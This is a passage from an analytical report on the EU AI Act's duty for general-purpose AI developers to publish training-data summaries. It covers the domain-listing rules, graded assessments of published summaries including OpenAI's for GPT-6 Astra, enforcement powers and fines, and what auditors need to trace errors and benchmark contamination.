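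The list of domains matters most to rightsholders. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company has to list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, while smaller firms list 5% or 1,000. A newspaper would probably appear on an honest list, but a blogger with sixty pages probably wouldn't, so the rule helps the owners who were already the easiest to deal with. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it is unclear whether the 10% applies to each kind of content or to all of it together, and how to measure size. If companies ranked everything together by file size, video sites could push text sites off the list.

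A company can leave Common Crawl text off the list entirely by entering it as a public dataset under a single name. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that licensed data requires even less detail. A company with permission for all its data can therefore disclose the least about its sources, which is reasonable for copyright but unhelpful to anyone checking the data for errors.

### What companies have published

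Companies were slow to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes OpenAI's account of the model's data as brief and nothing like the official form. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four summaries and one similar document, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They graded each document on 242 points covering its completeness, its clarity and how far a rightsholder could act on it. Apertus got an A for transparency, and the document for Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D.

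Developers published more summaries as enforcement approached. By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally by the same team at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. Of the 64 graded summaries, six had an A or A+ for transparency, all from developers of open models such as Apertus and Baguettotron. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had a D+ for usefulness. The grades measure how well a company filled in the form, and the team cannot check whether the answers are true.

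AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) lists what the summaries available in August left out. No company listed the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version, so an outsider couldn't look up which pages it contained. None mentioned the sources at issue in current lawsuits. Reddit, for instance, has sued Anthropic over its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary doesn't mention crawled domains.

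That last omission covered undisputed websites as well as disputed ones. It would be stronger evidence that the companies feared lawsuits if they had left out only the disputed sites.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that a developer can complete a disclosure form and still reveal little about its data. Under domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". It ticks neither yes nor no when asked whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, and describes broad partnerships that may include access to archives. The only crawler it names is GPTBot, and it gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so someone else's crawler must have collected some of those pages.

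A newspaper that blocked GPTBot in September 2023 might want to know whether the model was trained on its articles from 2019. OpenAI confirms in the summary that it used Common Crawl, which may well have copied them. It also says it takes steps to apply GPTBot blocks to the domains in public datasets. But without a list of domains or a Common Crawl version, the newspaper can't tell whether those steps removed its articles.

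### Enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Older models have until August 2027 to comply, as with the copyright-policy duty. The law firm WilmerHale explains that the Commission will not audit the training content itself but can act on complaints.

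The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) links the requests to hacking incidents involving AI models, so training data may not be the priority. The Dublin team cites a press report that the AI Office is also investigating the summaries.

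Whether a fine would lead developers to disclose more depends on how it compares with the legal risk of disclosure. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum fine is 300 million euros. Anthropic settled its authors' lawsuit for 1.5 billion dollars. Ignoring the exchange rate, a company that expected a full list of sources to raise its chance of such a settlement by more than 20 percentage points would do better to stay vague and pay the fine. American rights holders can read the summaries published in Europe, so the European duty to disclose also raises legal risk in the United States. Losing access to the EU market would cost far more than the fine, but the Commission would have to be willing to impose that penalty for a vague summary.

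### What an auditor needs

Before the Commission wrote its form, Open Future (2024) proposed that companies give, for each dataset, its source, how they crawled it, the main domains and any licence. An auditor would need a little more than that to check a single document:

| Record | Olmo 3, with published data | GPT-6 Astra, from its summary |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Anyone can search the text | Kinds of site, and Common Crawl without a version |
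| Collection date | Common Crawl dates each copy | One period of 13 years |
| Terms of use | Common Crawl's own terms, seldom the writer's | General remarks about partnerships |
| Permission when copied | Old robots.txt files survive in web archives | A general statement that GPTBot respects robots.txt |
| Later removal | Visible if the team keeps its old versions | Steps to apply refusals, but no list of removals |

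Even for Olmo 3, the terms covering the data are the least well documented part, and scattered rights are plainly the cause. A project can publish every page it used without knowing what terms each commenter on those pages agreed to.

To trace an error, an auditor needs only the source and, for reworded text, the original page. Suppose a model gives 19 May 1915 as the start of the Gallipoli campaign, the wrong date that one of the rewording methods introduced. An auditor with the corpus could search for the date, find the reworded page and compare it with the original. If the developer provides only a summary of the corpus, the auditor can show that the model is wrong but can't find where the error came from.

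Test contamination means that a model has seen the test questions during training. If a share *c* of the questions is in the corpus, the model gets a share *m* of those right, and it would get a share *s* right on new questions, then:

measured score = c × m + (1 − c) × s

If a model can answer 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions are in its training corpus and it gets 95% of those right, it scores 67%. That seven-point gain is larger than most of the differences between models trained with and without restricted text. An auditor with access to the corpus could drop the contaminated questions and recover the 60%. No company reports the overlap in full, so outsiders can't make that correction for closed models, and a comparison between an open corpus and a closed one may make the closed one look better than it is.

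Compliance is the hardest to check, because it depends on dates and permissions as well as text. Owners could get part of what they need from a lookup service that reports whether a document is in a corpus without releasing the corpus. Islam and Zaman mention an existing tool that does this, Data Portraits. But telling an owner that a work is in the corpus creates the same legal risk as publishing it in a list, so a developer who won't publish the list has little reason to offer the service. A confidential audit by a regulator would avoid that problem for errors and test contamination, since the auditor could report the results without naming sources, but it would not help a freelancer who wants to know whether a developer used her article.
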